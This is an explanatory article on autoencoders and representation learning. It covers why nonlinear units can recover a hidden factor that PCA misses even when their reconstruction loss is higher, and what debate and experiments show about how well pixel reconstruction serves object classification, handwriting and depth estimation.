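loss ≈ constant + A·m_u² + B·m_u²·m_v

with

A = g₂E[λ²]/2 and B = g₃E[λ²ν] / (2√(1 + E[ν²]))

Here g₂ is the average of (σ(h)² − 2hσ(h))(h² − 1) over a standard normal h, and g₃ is the same average with h³ − 3h in place of h² − 1. In the main example, a linear unit has A = −1 and B = 0, so the loss has the same formula as in the spiked covariance model. For ReLU, A is −0.5 and B is about −0.28.

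Now let w follow the gradient downhill in very small steps while keeping its length at 1. To leading order, the overlaps change according to

dm_u/dt = −2A·m_u

dm_v/dt = −B·m_u²

If A is negative, m_u grows exponentially from any small starting value. The right-hand side of the second equation doesn't contain m_v, so m_v doesn't need a nonzero starting value to grow. As long as B isn't zero, any movement of w towards u* also pushes it towards v*. For a linear unit B is always zero, because −h² contributes nothing beyond the second order.

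With a million dimensions, a random w typically starts with overlaps of about 0.001. For ReLU, m_u grows to 0.3 by about time 5.7. By then the pull has added about 0.013 to m_v, which is about 13 times m_v's typical starting size. With 100 million dimensions, the starting overlaps are ten times smaller, but m_u takes only 2.3 units of time longer to reach 0.3, and the pull still adds about 0.013 to m_v.

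When the factors are independent, this pull is absent because all terms of the form m_uᵖ·m_v vanish. The first term that involves v* alone is proportional to m_v⁴, so its gradient is proportional to m_v³, which is about 10⁻⁹ at the start in a million dimensions. The growth of m_u can even shrink m_v, because w has a fixed length.

Conde Mendes and colleagues use these equations to prove a theorem about weak recovery, meaning that an overlap stays above a fixed positive value however large the dimension d. If A is negative and B is not zero, w weakly recovers both spikes in a time proportional to log d. If B is zero, the next term, m_u³·m_v, can produce the same result. If A is zero or positive, w weakly recovers neither spike before a time of order √d.

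### Which activations find v*

| Activation | Finds u* | Finds v* when k* = 2 | Finds v* when k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | no |
| tanh | yes | no | yes |
| ELU, GELU, Swish, sigmoid | yes | yes | yes |
| Square, σ(h) = h² | no | no | no |

ELU, GELU and Swish resemble ReLU but replace its flat negative half with a curve. Tanh and sigmoid are both S-shaped, but tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and sigmoid from 0 to 1.

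Tanh fails in the main example because of its symmetry. Since tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), the expression σ(h)² − 2hσ(h) has the same value for h and −h. A lopsided distribution of h therefore does not lower the loss, and g₃ is zero. The sigmoid is a tanh curve rescaled and shifted up by one half, and the shift breaks the symmetry and lets the unit find v*. The activation has to respond to the particular kind of dependence in the data, which nonlinearity alone does not guarantee.

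The situation reverses for k* = 3. Conde Mendes and colleagues give an example in which ν is 1 or −1, with the same sign as λ when |λ| is above about 1.18 and the opposite sign otherwise. Then E[λν] and E[λ²ν] are both zero, but E[λ³ν] is about 1.11. The pull must now come from the term in m_u³·m_v, which depends on the activation's fourth-order coefficient. That coefficient is nonzero for tanh. It is zero for a linear unit, and therefore also for ReLU, whose coefficient is exactly half the linear unit's. In simulations with 2,000 dimensions, tanh and sigmoid units began to recover v* once they had enough data, while linear and ReLU units did no better than a random direction.

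The square fails for a different reason. Its A is positive, so moving towards u* raises the loss. Without growth along u*, nothing pulls w towards v*.

The "yes" entries hold for every distribution of the factors with the stated k*, but the "no" entries for tanh and ReLU mean only that counterexamples exist. Tanh fails at k* = 2 if E[λᵖν] is zero for every odd p, which is true whenever λ is normal and ν is the same for λ and −λ. If E[λ³ν] were not zero, the fourth-order term would let tanh find v*. The counterexample for ReLU at k* = 3 is ν = λ³ − 3λ. The proof of failure also needs a condition on the m_u²·m_v² term, so that the remaining forces push m_v back towards zero.

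The results also depend on the length of w, which the table assumes is 1. Longer weights can undo any of the successes. If a ReLU unit's weights have length r, A has the sign of r² − 2, so a length above √2 makes the reconstruction overshoot so much that u* no longer attracts w. Shorter weights can help. With σ(h) = h² + h − 1, the theorem predicts that w finds neither spike at length 1 but both at length 1/√2. When Conde Mendes and colleagues let training set the length, this activation reached a larger overlap with v* than any other they tested. They state that no choice of length helps with the failures in the table.

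The theorem also assumes a smooth loss. ReLU and ELU have kinks, so for them the prediction strictly applies only to smooth approximations with the same first four Hermite coefficients. The theorem describes only the start of training, and it assumes training on the exact average loss, which would require unlimited data. Once an overlap is no longer small, all the higher terms matter, and the final overlaps depend on the details of the activation and the factors.

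Conde Mendes and colleagues convert training time into a number of examples by multiplying it by d, a heuristic they don't prove. It suggests that training with one fresh example per step would find both spikes after about d log d examples in the successful cases, and would need at least about d^1.5 examples when A isn't negative.

### The best possible recovery

A nonlinear autoencoder may beat PCA and still have a much higher error than the best possible method. To measure the gap, Conde Mendes and colleagues use the Bayes-optimal estimator, which is given the process that generates the data and the distribution of the factors, but not the spikes themselves. It averages over all pairs of spikes that could have produced the sample, weighted by their probability, which gives the smallest possible expected squared error.

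Computing that average directly is impractical in high dimensions, so they also study approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimates of both spikes. Researchers widely believe that AMP is the best of a large class of efficient algorithms for problems like this, though they have proved it only in some settings.

For any finite k* of at least 2, AMP finds both spikes once the number of inputs per dimension exceeds the threshold at which PCA starts to detect u* alone. In the main example, this threshold is 1. A linear correlation between λ and ν lowers the threshold, for instance to 0.64 if λ is standard normal and ν is its sign.

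The calculation behind this threshold shows the same order of events as in the autoencoder. AMP first gains some overlap with u*. If q_u is the square of that overlap and there are α inputs per dimension, the squared overlap with v* after the next step is approximately

α·q_u^(k*)·E[λ^(k*)·ν]² / ((1 + E[ν²])·k*!)

In the main example this is 0.245αq_u². With two inputs per dimension and an overlap of 0.32 with u*, the overlap with v* becomes about 0.07. A larger k* makes this first step smaller but never zero. AMP also does not require choosing an activation, because it uses the true distribution of the factors and so can use whichever moment the dependence appears in.

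In simulations of the main example with 10,000 dimensions, AMP matched the predicted performance of the Bayes-optimal estimator, so an efficient algorithm can apparently recover as much here as any method could. When the factors are independent, AMP fails to find v* from any number of inputs proportional to d, which is consistent with the difficulty Bardone and Goldt found. Conde Mendes and colleagues leave open what happens when the factors are dependent but k* is infinite.

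### Training on a finite sample

In practice an autoencoder minimizes its average loss on a fixed set of inputs. Conde Mendes and colleagues predict the overlaps at the lowest point of this training loss, in the limit where the number of inputs and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. They build on *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* (Cui and Zdeborová, 2023), which gave closed-form test errors for a related network that removes noise from data.

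These predictions, and the predicted performance of the Bayes-optimal estimator, come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The method usually gives correct answers but includes steps without a general proof, so the predictions are not theorems. For the autoencoder, the calculation also assumes replica symmetry, roughly that the training loss doesn't have many unrelated, equally good minima. If that assumption fails, the predicted training loss is only a lower bound on the true minimum.

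To check the predictions, Conde Mendes and colleagues trained autoencoders on the main example with 2,000 dimensions in 30 runs, each with new random initial weights and new data. As the theorem suggests, linear and tanh units found only u*, while ReLU and ELU units found both spikes. GELU, Swish and sigmoid units also found both in a smaller set of runs with 1,000 dimensions.

The linear unit needed the least data to find u*, and every nonlinear unit in the study began to detect it only above the PCA threshold. At 1.7 inputs per dimension, the ReLU unit's overlap with v* was still shrinking like 1/√d as the dimension grew, so it had not recovered that spike at all. AMP can find both spikes from the same amount of data. With few inputs, a linear autoencoder can therefore have the better code even when judged by how well it recovers the latent factors, because it has found one spike and the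 ReLU unit may have found neither.

The replica prediction clearly differs from the simulations in one case, when networks with the ordinary tanh activation are trained on fewer than about two inputs per dimension. Neither the training loss nor the test loss then matches the prediction. The mismatch disappears for tanh(h/4), a flatter curve that Conde Mendes and colleagues use in their main comparison of losses. They found only a small drift when they varied the dimension from 100 to 6,400, so the limited size of the simulations probably doesn't explain the mismatch. Thirty separate runs at 0.48 inputs per dimension also showed no sign of unstable training. The researchers suspect that the loss has several competing minima in this case and that replica symmetry fails.

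## Lower test loss and worse classification in the same model

On these data, the ReLU and ELU units that find both spikes reconstruct new inputs less accurately than the linear unit that misses v*. Conde Mendes and colleagues explain this with a geometric argument, then use a classification task to measure how useful each unit's weights are.

### Why the linear unit has the lower loss

Whatever the activation, the reconstruction wσ(w·x) is a multiple of w, so it lies on the line through the origin along w. Let r be the length of w, let e = w/r be the unit vector in the same direction, and let h = e·x. The point on the line closest to x is its orthogonal projection, he. The unit instead places the reconstruction at ce, where c = rσ(rh). Since x − he is perpendicular to the line, Pythagoras' theorem gives

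‖x − ce‖² = ‖x − he‖² + (c − h)²

A linear unit with weights e outputs he, so its error is just the first term. The loss of any other unit is the loss of the linear unit in the same direction plus the average of (c − h)², which is never negative. For a ReLU unit of length 1, c equals h when h is positive and zero otherwise, so its error is h² larger than the linear unit's on every input with a negative h.

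This holds for any set of inputs. A linear autoencoder trained to its minimum also has the best direction for its training set, so no nonlinear unit can have a lower training loss. A nonlinear unit might still have a lower test loss, because a linear unit trained on few inputs may point away from u*, and the nonlinear unit might point closer to it. With unlimited data, the linear unit finds u* exactly, so no nonlinear unit can have a lower test loss either.

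In *Autoencoders reloaded*, Bourlard and Kabil (2022) call the hidden nonlinearity a handicap for minimizing squared error when the output layer is linear. They add that solutions with higher error may still give better features.

### How little v* changes the loss

With 2,000 dimensions and E[λ²] = 1, as in the main example, the average squared length of an input is 2,001. As in the spiked covariance model, a linear unit has a loss of 1,999 along the visible spike, here u*, and 2,000 along any perpendicular direction, including v*.

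The linear loss therefore can't be used to distinguish v* from pure noise. Even the choice between u* and v* changes the loss by only 0.05%, so Conde Mendes and colleagues plot each unit's loss minus that of the linear unit. They also test on two million new inputs, which reduces the sampling error in the average squared length to about 0.045.

For a ReLU unit with unlimited data, the lowest loss, calculated numerically, is about 1,999.98. At that loss, the weights have an overlap of 0.98 with u* and 0.20 with v*. A linear unit with weights in the same direction would have a loss of 1,999.04. Nearly all of the ReLU unit's disadvantage therefore comes from outputting zero for half the inputs, and only 0.04 comes from the weights tilting towards v*.

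### Predicting a label from the weights

In the classification task, the label of an input is the sign of x·v*, and the prediction is the sign of x·w. Conde Mendes and colleagues imagine a user who has too few labeled inputs to improve w by fine-tuning. The classification error then depends only on what the autoencoder learned without labels.

A linear unit along u* is right half the time, because changing the sign of an input's coordinate along u* gives an equally likely input with the same label but the opposite prediction. The table shows the expected results for single test inputs with unlimited training data.

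| Unit | Loss | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, along u* | 1,999 | 50% |
| Linear, along v* | 2,000 | 100% |
| Linear, along a noise direction | 2,000 | 50% |
| ReLU, along u* | 2,000 | 50% |
| ReLU, at its lowest loss | 1,999.98 | 55% |

The ReLU unit's advantage is small on single inputs, but the experiments used averages. Conde Mendes and colleagues drew 100 inputs at a time, split them by label and averaged each group, which gave one test point per class. They repeated this until they had 10,000 labeled points. Averaging shrinks the noise but doesn't change the difference between the classes along v*. For the ReLU unit in the last row of the table, it would reduce the error from about 45% to about 18%. The linear unit's error would stay at 50%, because both classes have a mean of zero along u*.

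The study's main text presents this averaging as a way to improve the results further, but the plotted error curves already include it. The curves therefore show how well the weights separate groups of about 50 inputs known to share a label, which is much easier than classifying a single input.

In these experiments, the linear unit had the lowest training and test loss, but its classification error stayed at chance. The units that recovered v* had higher loss and substantially lower classification error. A tanh(h/4) unit also had a higher loss than the linear unit but did not recover v*, so a higher loss does not indicate a better code either.

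Of the two successful activations, ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU but classified better once there were enough training inputs per dimension. The shapes of their curves suggest why. ELU follows the straight line more closely for small negative inputs, so its reconstructions are closer to the projection. At length 1 and along u*, its loss is about 1,999.34, compared with 2,000 for ReLU. But the lopsided response that makes ReLU reconstruct poorly also pulls its weights towards v*. The coefficient B, which sets the strength of that pull early in training, is about −0.28 for ReLU and −0.17 for ELU. Because B describes only the start of training, it does not fully explain the final ranking.

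### Adding a second unit

In practice, people compare sizes more often than activations, so Conde Mendes and colleagues also trained autoencoders with two units, whose outputs add up to the reconstruction. The second unit lowered the training and test loss for every activation they tested, but it also slightly reduced the overlaps with the spikes. A user who chose the width by test loss would pick two units and get marginally worse weights by this measure.

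The fall in overlap is weaker evidence than the classification result because the measure includes only the larger of the two units' overlaps with each spike. Two linear units can together represent u* fully while each has an overlap of only 0.71 with it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect mixing between units, which a linear probe can undo.

Adding the second unit also widened the gap between the linear and nonlinear losses. The geometric argument still applies, with a plane in place of the line. With unlimited data, the best two linear units have a loss of 1,998, because the second unit removes the variance of one more direction. All the remaining directions have variance 1, so using that unit for v* would reduce the loss no more than using it for any other.

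### How far the example generalizes

The label is designed to favor a unit that captures v*. If the label were the sign of x·u*, the linear unit would be right every time with unlimited data, and the ReLU unit about 95% of the time. The unit with the lower loss would then also be the better classifier. The task also adds little independent evidence that the ReLU unit's code is better, since the classification error follows directly from the overlaps. It mainly shows how much accuracy a user who needed v* would lose with a code that missed it.

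The chance-level error also depends on how the user predicts the label from the code. In the main example, inputs with a large |λ| have a positive ν, so an extreme value along u* makes a positive label more likely. A rule that predicts a positive label when the linear unit's output is above 1.23 or below −1.23 would be right for about 61% of single inputs, which is better than the ReLU unit achieves with the sign rule. So the linear code contains some information about the label, but a linear classifier cannot use it. Averaging the test inputs also removes most of this information, because positive and negative values along u* cancel.

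A more serious limitation is that the main comparison is between different architectures. Within the ReLU architecture, the unit with the lower loss also has the better code, so a user comparing two ReLU units on enough test data would be right to prefer it. Tilting the weights from u* towards v* lowers the loss from 2,000 to 1,999.98, and gradient descent finds v* because of that small reduction. The example therefore shows that reconstruction loss can mislead a user who compares models with different activations, but not that it misleads one who compares runs or checkpoints of the same model.

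Even between architectures, the ranking depends on what the user holds fixed. Two ReLU units with opposite weights act as one linear unit, because ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h. If both tilt towards v* as the single ReLU unit did, their joint loss falls below 1,998.96, so the pair reconstructs better than one linear unit and also finds v*. However, the pair uses two code numbers, and two linear units would have a lower loss than this pair.

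The decoder is also unusually restricted, because it has to use the same weights as the encoder and can only place reconstructions on a straight line. Giving the decoder its own weights could make an ELU unit's code worse. Since ELU is almost linear near zero, the encoder could use tiny weights along u* and the decoder could use large ones to compensate. The loss would then approach 1,999, and the weights would have no component along v*. Bourlard and Kabil describe this way of reaching the PCA solution with a nonlinear hidden layer. Training does not always find it. In the 1988 experiments they recall, runs from random weights stopped at local minima with higher errors.

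A nonlinear decoder would change the ranking in the other direction. The inputs form a blurred U in the plane of u* and v*, so the decoder can roughly estimate the coordinate along v* from the coordinate along u*. The best such estimate lowers the loss from 1,999 to about 1,998.93. A low loss would then require the network to learn about v*. But the encoder could still output only the coordinate along u*, in which case all the information about v* would be in the decoder, and a user who kept only the encoder would gain nothing.

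Cui and Zdeborová found that another architectural change, a skip connection that passes the input directly to the output, gives a denoising autoencoder an advantage over its PCA-like counterpart. Conde Mendes and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only single-unit networks and one kind of hidden dependence. They leave larger networks and other training objectives as open questions.

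### Stopping training at the lowest test loss

Conde Mendes and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, *Early-stopping Too Late?*, for evidence about a single training run. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. These models learn to restore clean examples from noisy ones, so their loss is a kind of reconstruction loss. The paper reports that the generated samples become unusually similar to the training data before the test loss reaches its minimum.

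A longer study by Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, tests this on photographs of faces. They trained 15 models on different sets of 1,024 small grayscale images, then gave pairs of models the same starting noise and compared the faces they generated. Models that have learned only what is common to all faces should produce similar results. The paired models' faces became more alike at first, but began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. By the time it did, some generated faces shared features with their nearest training image, though fewer than one in a thousand was an outright copy by a standard criterion.

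To find the cause, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used artificial sequences of 16 symbols for which they could compute the ideal denoiser. The test loss depends on how far the model is from that ideal. The training loss has an additional term, which falls when the model becomes overconfident in its training examples and averages to zero on new data. Before the test loss reached its minimum, training reduced both the distance from the ideal and the additional term. The model was becoming more accurate overall, while its remaining errors became more biased towards its training examples.

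They attribute this to the order of learning. The network first learns coarse patterns, which even a small dataset shows reliably, and then finer ones for which it has too few examples. The biased phase was longer with 5,000 training sequences than with 12,000, and the bias became negligible with 70,000.

Stopping at the lowest test loss can still prevent outright memorization. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that early stopping can do this in diffusion models, and *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize* finds that the time before memorization begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. The bias that Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured is subtler and matters most for privacy. Conde Mendes and colleagues describe it as a bias in the models' representations, but the experiments measured generated samples and denoiser outputs and did not test whether an encoder's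 code became less useful.

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tracked the code during training, though with a method that has no decoder. Kakati used the LeJEPA objective, which compares the codes of two views of the same input, on synthetic images with three known factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the R² of a linear readout of those factors rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept trending downward throughout. Each epoch used newly generated images, so memorizing a fixed training set cannot explain the decline.

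In the runs that declined, the checkpoint with the lowest loss always came after the decline had begun. Choosing it lowered R² by a median of 0.21, the same as choosing the last checkpoint. These comparisons are between checkpoints of one model, so differences in architecture cannot explain them.

The decline depended on the training setup. It disappeared when the two views had related but not identical shapes. When Kakati raised the weight of the term that spreads out the codes to its recommended value, the decline occurred in only three of ten runs. Kakati also trained ten masked autoencoders, which predict hidden parts of an image, on the same data for the same number of epochs. All ten reached their highest R² at the end of training, so stopping early would not have improved it.

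## Natural images: pixel variance and object classes

Conde Mendes and colleagues constructed data in which PCA could not detect one factor. Something similar may occur naturally in photographs. A color photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and much of their variation comes from lighting, background and large areas of color. The object that gives the photograph its label may account for very little of that variation.

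Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is usually the case, and that training for reconstruction therefore produces poor codes for recognizing objects. They add that autoencoders learn the useful detail last, and that those with the same reconstruction loss can differ greatly in recognition accuracy. Later studies have reproduced several of these observations but dispute what they mean.

### Two kinds of similarity

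The objective that Balestriero and LeCun analyze is the one described earlier for linear codes, the label-prediction error plus β times the reconstruction error. Let X be the table of pixel values, centered and with one column per training image. Y is the table of labels, with a 1 in the row for each image's class and 0 elsewhere. H holds the codes, K numbers per image. If the matrices W and V predict the labels and the pixels from the codes, the loss is

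‖WH − Y‖² + β‖VH − X‖²

For any given codes, least squares gives the best W and V. Substituting them leaves a loss that depends only on the codes. If the encoder is flexible enough to produce any codes, the best ones span the K leading eigenvectors of

YᵀY + βXᵀX

Both matrices have one row and one column per image. The entry of YᵀY for two images is 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. The entry of XᵀX is large if the two images are bright and dark in the same places. The code therefore groups images partly by class and partly by pixel similarity, in proportions set by β.

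This explains the switch at β = 1/8 in the background-and-label data. Above that value, the label's weight of 1 + β per input is less than the background's weight of 9β.

Using a more flexible encoder does not remove this trade-off. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the decoder is linear, even a nonlinear encoder converges to PCA as β grows. They also show that when the decoder is nonlinear, the linear analysis applies only at the start of training.

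### Measuring the alignment

When β is very large, the code consists of the first k principal components, and we can ask how well it predicts the labels. Let vⱼ be the list of values that the j-th component takes across the training images, scaled to length 1. Then ‖Yvⱼ‖² is the amount of label structure that a linear fit can get from that component. The alignment measure adds this up for the first k components and divides by the total for all of them:

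alignment(k) = Σⱼ≤ₖ ‖Yvⱼ‖² / Σⱼ ‖Yvⱼ‖²

The published formula uses YᵀY instead of Y, but the two versions give the same value when all classes have the same number of images. An alignment of 1 means that, on the training data, a linear predictor predicts the labels as well from the first k components as from all the pixels.

Suppose the data have three components with variances 9, 4 and 1, which explain 10%, 20% and 50% of the variation in the labels, respectively. The components are uncorrelated, so together they explain 80%.

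| Components kept | Pixel variance captured | Label variation explained | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 10% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 93% | 30% | 0.375 |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 1 |

A two-unit autoencoder would reconstruct these data well but lose most of the information a linear classifier could use. The variances affect the alignment only by determining the order in which the components enter the code.

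Balestriero and LeCun computed the measure for seven image datasets. For images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, reconstruction and classification were closely aligned even when k was only 20% of the number of pixel values. Alignment was weaker for CIFAR-10, whose small photographs have backgrounds, and weaker still for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but 100 classes instead of 10. It was weakest for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, where it rose linearly with k and reached 1 only when the code kept every direction.

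A straight line means that the label structure is spread evenly over the components, so the high-variance directions predict the class as well as the others do. Randomly shuffled labels would also give a straight line, because the measure uses training error and every component would explain about the same small share of the label variation by chance. With TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images and 12,288 components, the components together would explain about 12% of the label variation by chance. Part of the line may therefore reflect overfitting.

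The measure also captures only linear relations. A dark dog on snow and a white dog on grass may have opposite pixel values in the same places, which would make it hard for a linear fit to put them in one class. Balestriero and LeCun turned to filtered images to find out what a nonlinear classifier can use.

### Classifying filtered images

In one experiment, researchers projected all of a dataset's training and test images onto a chosen set of principal directions, then trained a new ResNet-9, a small convolutional classifier, on the projected images. On TinyImageNet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top directions that hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions that hold only 20%.

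The two percentages add up to more than 100, so the sets overlap. The top set starts with the direction of largest variance and adds others in descending order until the total is 90%. The bottom set starts with the direction of smallest variance and adds others in ascending order until the total is 20%. The directions between 80% and 90% of cumulative variance, counted from the largest, are in both sets.

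The number of directions in each set depends on how quickly the variances fall. *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, Ghandikota's Brown University thesis, supervised by Balestriero, models the variance of the k-th direction in photographs as proportional to 1/k^α, with α between 1.2 and 2.2. If α is 1.6, the directions for images the size of TinyImageNet's would divide as follows.

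| Set | Directions | Number of directions | Pixel variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 to 26 | 26 | 90% |
| Bottom | 9 to 12,288 | 12,280 | 20% |
| In both | 9 to 26 | 18 | 10% |

So "bottom" here means nearly the whole image except its coarsest patterns. If α were 1.2, the top set would grow to about 1,050 directions, but the bottom set would still contain 98% of all directions.

This makes the result less surprising, though it still matters for reconstruction loss. An autoencoder that kept only the top set would remove 90% of the error it could remove, and its reconstructions would look roughly right, but the missing 10% of the variance would include detail that a classifier needs.

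Balestriero and LeCun found the same ordering on their other datasets with backgrounds, with and without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The gap was larger for images with higher resolution and finer classes. For images without backgrounds, where the alignment measure had been high, the bottom set had no such advantage. In the paper's filtered ImageNet photographs, objects are easier to recognize from the bottom 25% of the variance than from the top 75%, which shows blurred areas of color.

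### The redundancy objection

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, ran similar experiments but sized the bands by number of directions instead of by variance. They sorted the principal directions of CIFAR-10, divided them into bands with equal numbers of directions, and trained a classifier on each band. Accuracy was highest for the top band and fell along the spectrum, but even the last band gave 20%, twice chance for ten classes.

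For ImageNet, where PCA would have taken too much computation, they used bands of spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. Low frequencies correspond closely to high-variance directions. Every band gave more than 60% accuracy. The band from 30 to 45 gave 65%, even though people cannot recognize the objects in the filtered pictures. These bands are less equal in size than those for CIFAR-10, because the ring from 30 to 45 contains about five times as many frequencies as the disc below 15.

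The pattern also appeared in other tasks. Networks could label the regions of a street scene, estimate depth or track motion from the low, middle or high frequencies alone, though errors were usually somewhat larger for high frequencies. Even randomly chosen bands worked fairly well.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that many parts of the spectrum contain the same information about the task. They estimated how much information each pair of bands shares and found a lot of overlap, with little unique to any band except the top one. The classifiers are stronger evidence, because the estimate wrongly treats class labels as normally distributed numbers. The overlap is incomplete, since accuracy kept rising, by less each time, as they added finer detail to the coarse image.

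They say their numbers are consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's, and they dispute only the interpretation. The tail of the spectrum has to include almost every direction to hold as much variance as the head. When the head and tail have the same number of directions, the head performs better.

The right comparison depends on what limits the autoencoder. If the limit is the number of code units, we should compare equal numbers of directions, and on CIFAR-10 the directions that PCA chooses are better for classification than any other band. A code that combines directions from many bands might be better still, but neither experiment tested this. If the code has plenty of units and we want to know what we can infer from a given loss, we should compare equal amounts of variance. A reconstruction that explains 90% of the variance can lack a lot of information about the class.

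The same information may also be harder to learn from one part of the data than from another. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct an extreme case. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and a last coordinate equal to δ or −δ, where δ is tiny. The sign of the last coordinate is the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that takes an exponentially growing number of examples to learn. An autoencoder that dropped the last coordinate would raise its loss by only δ² and lose no information, but its code would be nearly useless for learning the label from a realistic amount of data.

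In the same example, a change of size δ in the input can erase the label, which is a weakness of low-variance features. Prach and Lampert confirm on CIFAR-10 that directions with very little variance can support good accuracy, but that a classifier relying on them is not robust to small, deliberate changes to the image. Someone who needs that robustness has a reason to prefer the directions that reconstruction favors.

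Low-variance directions can still carry signal, however. In a set of driving and flying scenes, Ramesh and colleagues estimated the camera noise and found it well below the signal even in the lowest-variance directions. A classifier can amplify a weak signal if it contains little noise, but squared reconstruction error gives a weak signal little weight regardless of the noise.

### From filtered images to codes

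In their main experiments, both groups tested classifiers trained on filtered images with all the training labels. These experiments did not test an autoencoder's code, so the results may not carry over directly to autoencoders.

The result applies most directly to a linear autoencoder. Its K-unit code contains the same information as an image filtered to the top K directions, because a matrix can turn either into the other. If a ResNet-9 reaches only 45% on those images, a linear probe on the code will probably do worse, since the probe is a much simpler classifier. The ResNet-9's accuracy is therefore a rough upper limit on how accurately the code can be classified, though a better network might raise it.

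A nonlinear autoencoder can explain 90% of the variance without keeping the same directions as PCA. Its code might represent the position and shape of an edge in a few numbers, where PCA would need many components. We can then learn little about the code from accuracy on filtered images. If a reconstruction correctly shows a detail that the decoder could not have guessed from the rest of the picture, the code must contain that detail. But the code may also contain details missing from the reconstruction, because the decoder may have failed to use them.

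The filtered-image experiments also train each network from scratch, so they show what a network can learn from one band alone. Ramesh and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and filtered only the test images. Without frequencies below 30, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Fine detail is enough to learn from, but a network trained on whole pictures relies mainly on coarse patterns. This weakens the case that reconstruction discards what classifiers normally use, although the networks may rely on coarse patterns partly because they learn them first.

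### Tasks other than naming objects

The result for handwriting is the opposite of the result for photographs. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the projection test on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages. A recognizer trained on the directions with the most pixel variance was nearly as accurate as on the full images, while one trained on the directions with the least variance misread almost everything. Their explanation is that most of the pixel variance in a line of handwriting comes from ink strokes on plain paper, and the strokes are what is needed to read the text.

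If so, pixel reconstruction should suit this task, and their comparison of six pretraining methods is consistent with that. With the encoder frozen and a small recognizer trained on its codes, a masked autoencoder got 5.5% of characters wrong on average. The best of the four methods that did not reconstruct pixels got 10.6% wrong. All six used the same encoder design and the same handwriting, but each result comes from a single training run.

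In the projection test's example pictures, the top and bottom sets of directions each hold 80% of the variance, so they must share at least 60%. It is therefore puzzling that only the top set gives legible text. The few directions missing from the bottom set would have to be essential for reading, and the study does not explain why.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also measured how much better high-variance pixel directions predict each encoder's features than low-variance ones do. For every method, collections with a larger difference had lower error rates. But this compares easy collections with hard ones, so we can't use it to explain why one method reads better than another.

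Image representations are also used for tasks other than naming objects. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an enlarged masked autoencoder called Pixio on two billion images and compared it with DINOv3, a leading model that learns by matching codes instead of pixels. With both encoders frozen, a linear layer estimated the depth of indoor scenes with an error of 0.37 from Pixio's features and 0.56 from DINOv3's, though Pixio's encoder was smaller. Pixio was also better at 3D reconstruction and about equal at dividing images into labeled regions.

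The layout and distance of surfaces affect large areas of a picture, so pixel reconstruction would plausibly preserve them. Yang and colleagues put less emphasis on object classification, which they think other kinds of models should handle. Their results therefore don't challenge the finding about object classes, but they do contradict the broader claim in the title of Balestriero and LeCun's study that reconstruction gives uninformative features for perception.

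### Fine detail arrives late

Balestriero and LeCun trained nonlinear autoencoders on images and repeatedly measured how much the reconstructions varied along each principal direction of the data. The autoencoders captured the low-variance directions last, far behind the rest.

The linear model explains why the delay is so long. In that model, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance. If the variances fall as 1/k^1.6, the 1,000th direction takes about 40 times as long to learn as the 100th, and the remaining loss falls from 4.3% to 0.9% of the total variance between those two points. By the time it learned the 1,000th direction, an autoencoder would thus have spent more than 97% of its training time reducing the loss by about 3% of the total variance. These figures assume plain gradient descent and equally small starting weights, and they can differ for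 optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight.

As in the linear example, someone who sees the loss curve flatten might stop training too early, especially since the reconstructions look good long before training has finished. The ImageNet accuracy of masked autoencoders is still rising after 1,600 passes through the data, and Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is because the models learn fine detail late.

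That explanation combines two separate findings. The training curves show when each direction appears in the reconstructions, and the filtered images show which directions can support a classifier. Connecting them would require measuring a classifier's accuracy on the code as each group of directions appears, and checking that any gain comes from those directions.

Ramesh and colleagues confirm the first finding. They trained an autoencoder with 1,600 code units on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values. After 200 passes through the data, the largest errors were still in the high frequencies. But they doubt that this explains slow progress on classification. The variances in their datasets differ by a factor of more than a million, which ought to also slow supervised training, yet supervised networks learn these tasks fairly easily. They attribute this to the coarse part of the image,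 which networks learn quickly and which already contains most of what the task requires. On this view, masked autoencoders train slowly for some other reason, which Ramesh and colleagues do not identify.

### Equal loss, unequal accuracy

In their most direct test of an autoencoder's code, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The two autoencoders in each pair had the same architecture, code size and training settings. They trained one only to reconstruct the images, and the other also to reduce the error of a linear classifier that predicted the labels from its code.

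The two had nearly the same reconstruction loss on both training and test images, and their reconstructions looked alike. But for a given reconstruction loss, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%, and codes trained with labels gave the higher accuracy. The gap remained when a nonlinear probe replaced the linear one, so training with labels did more than rearrange the same information for a linear classifier.

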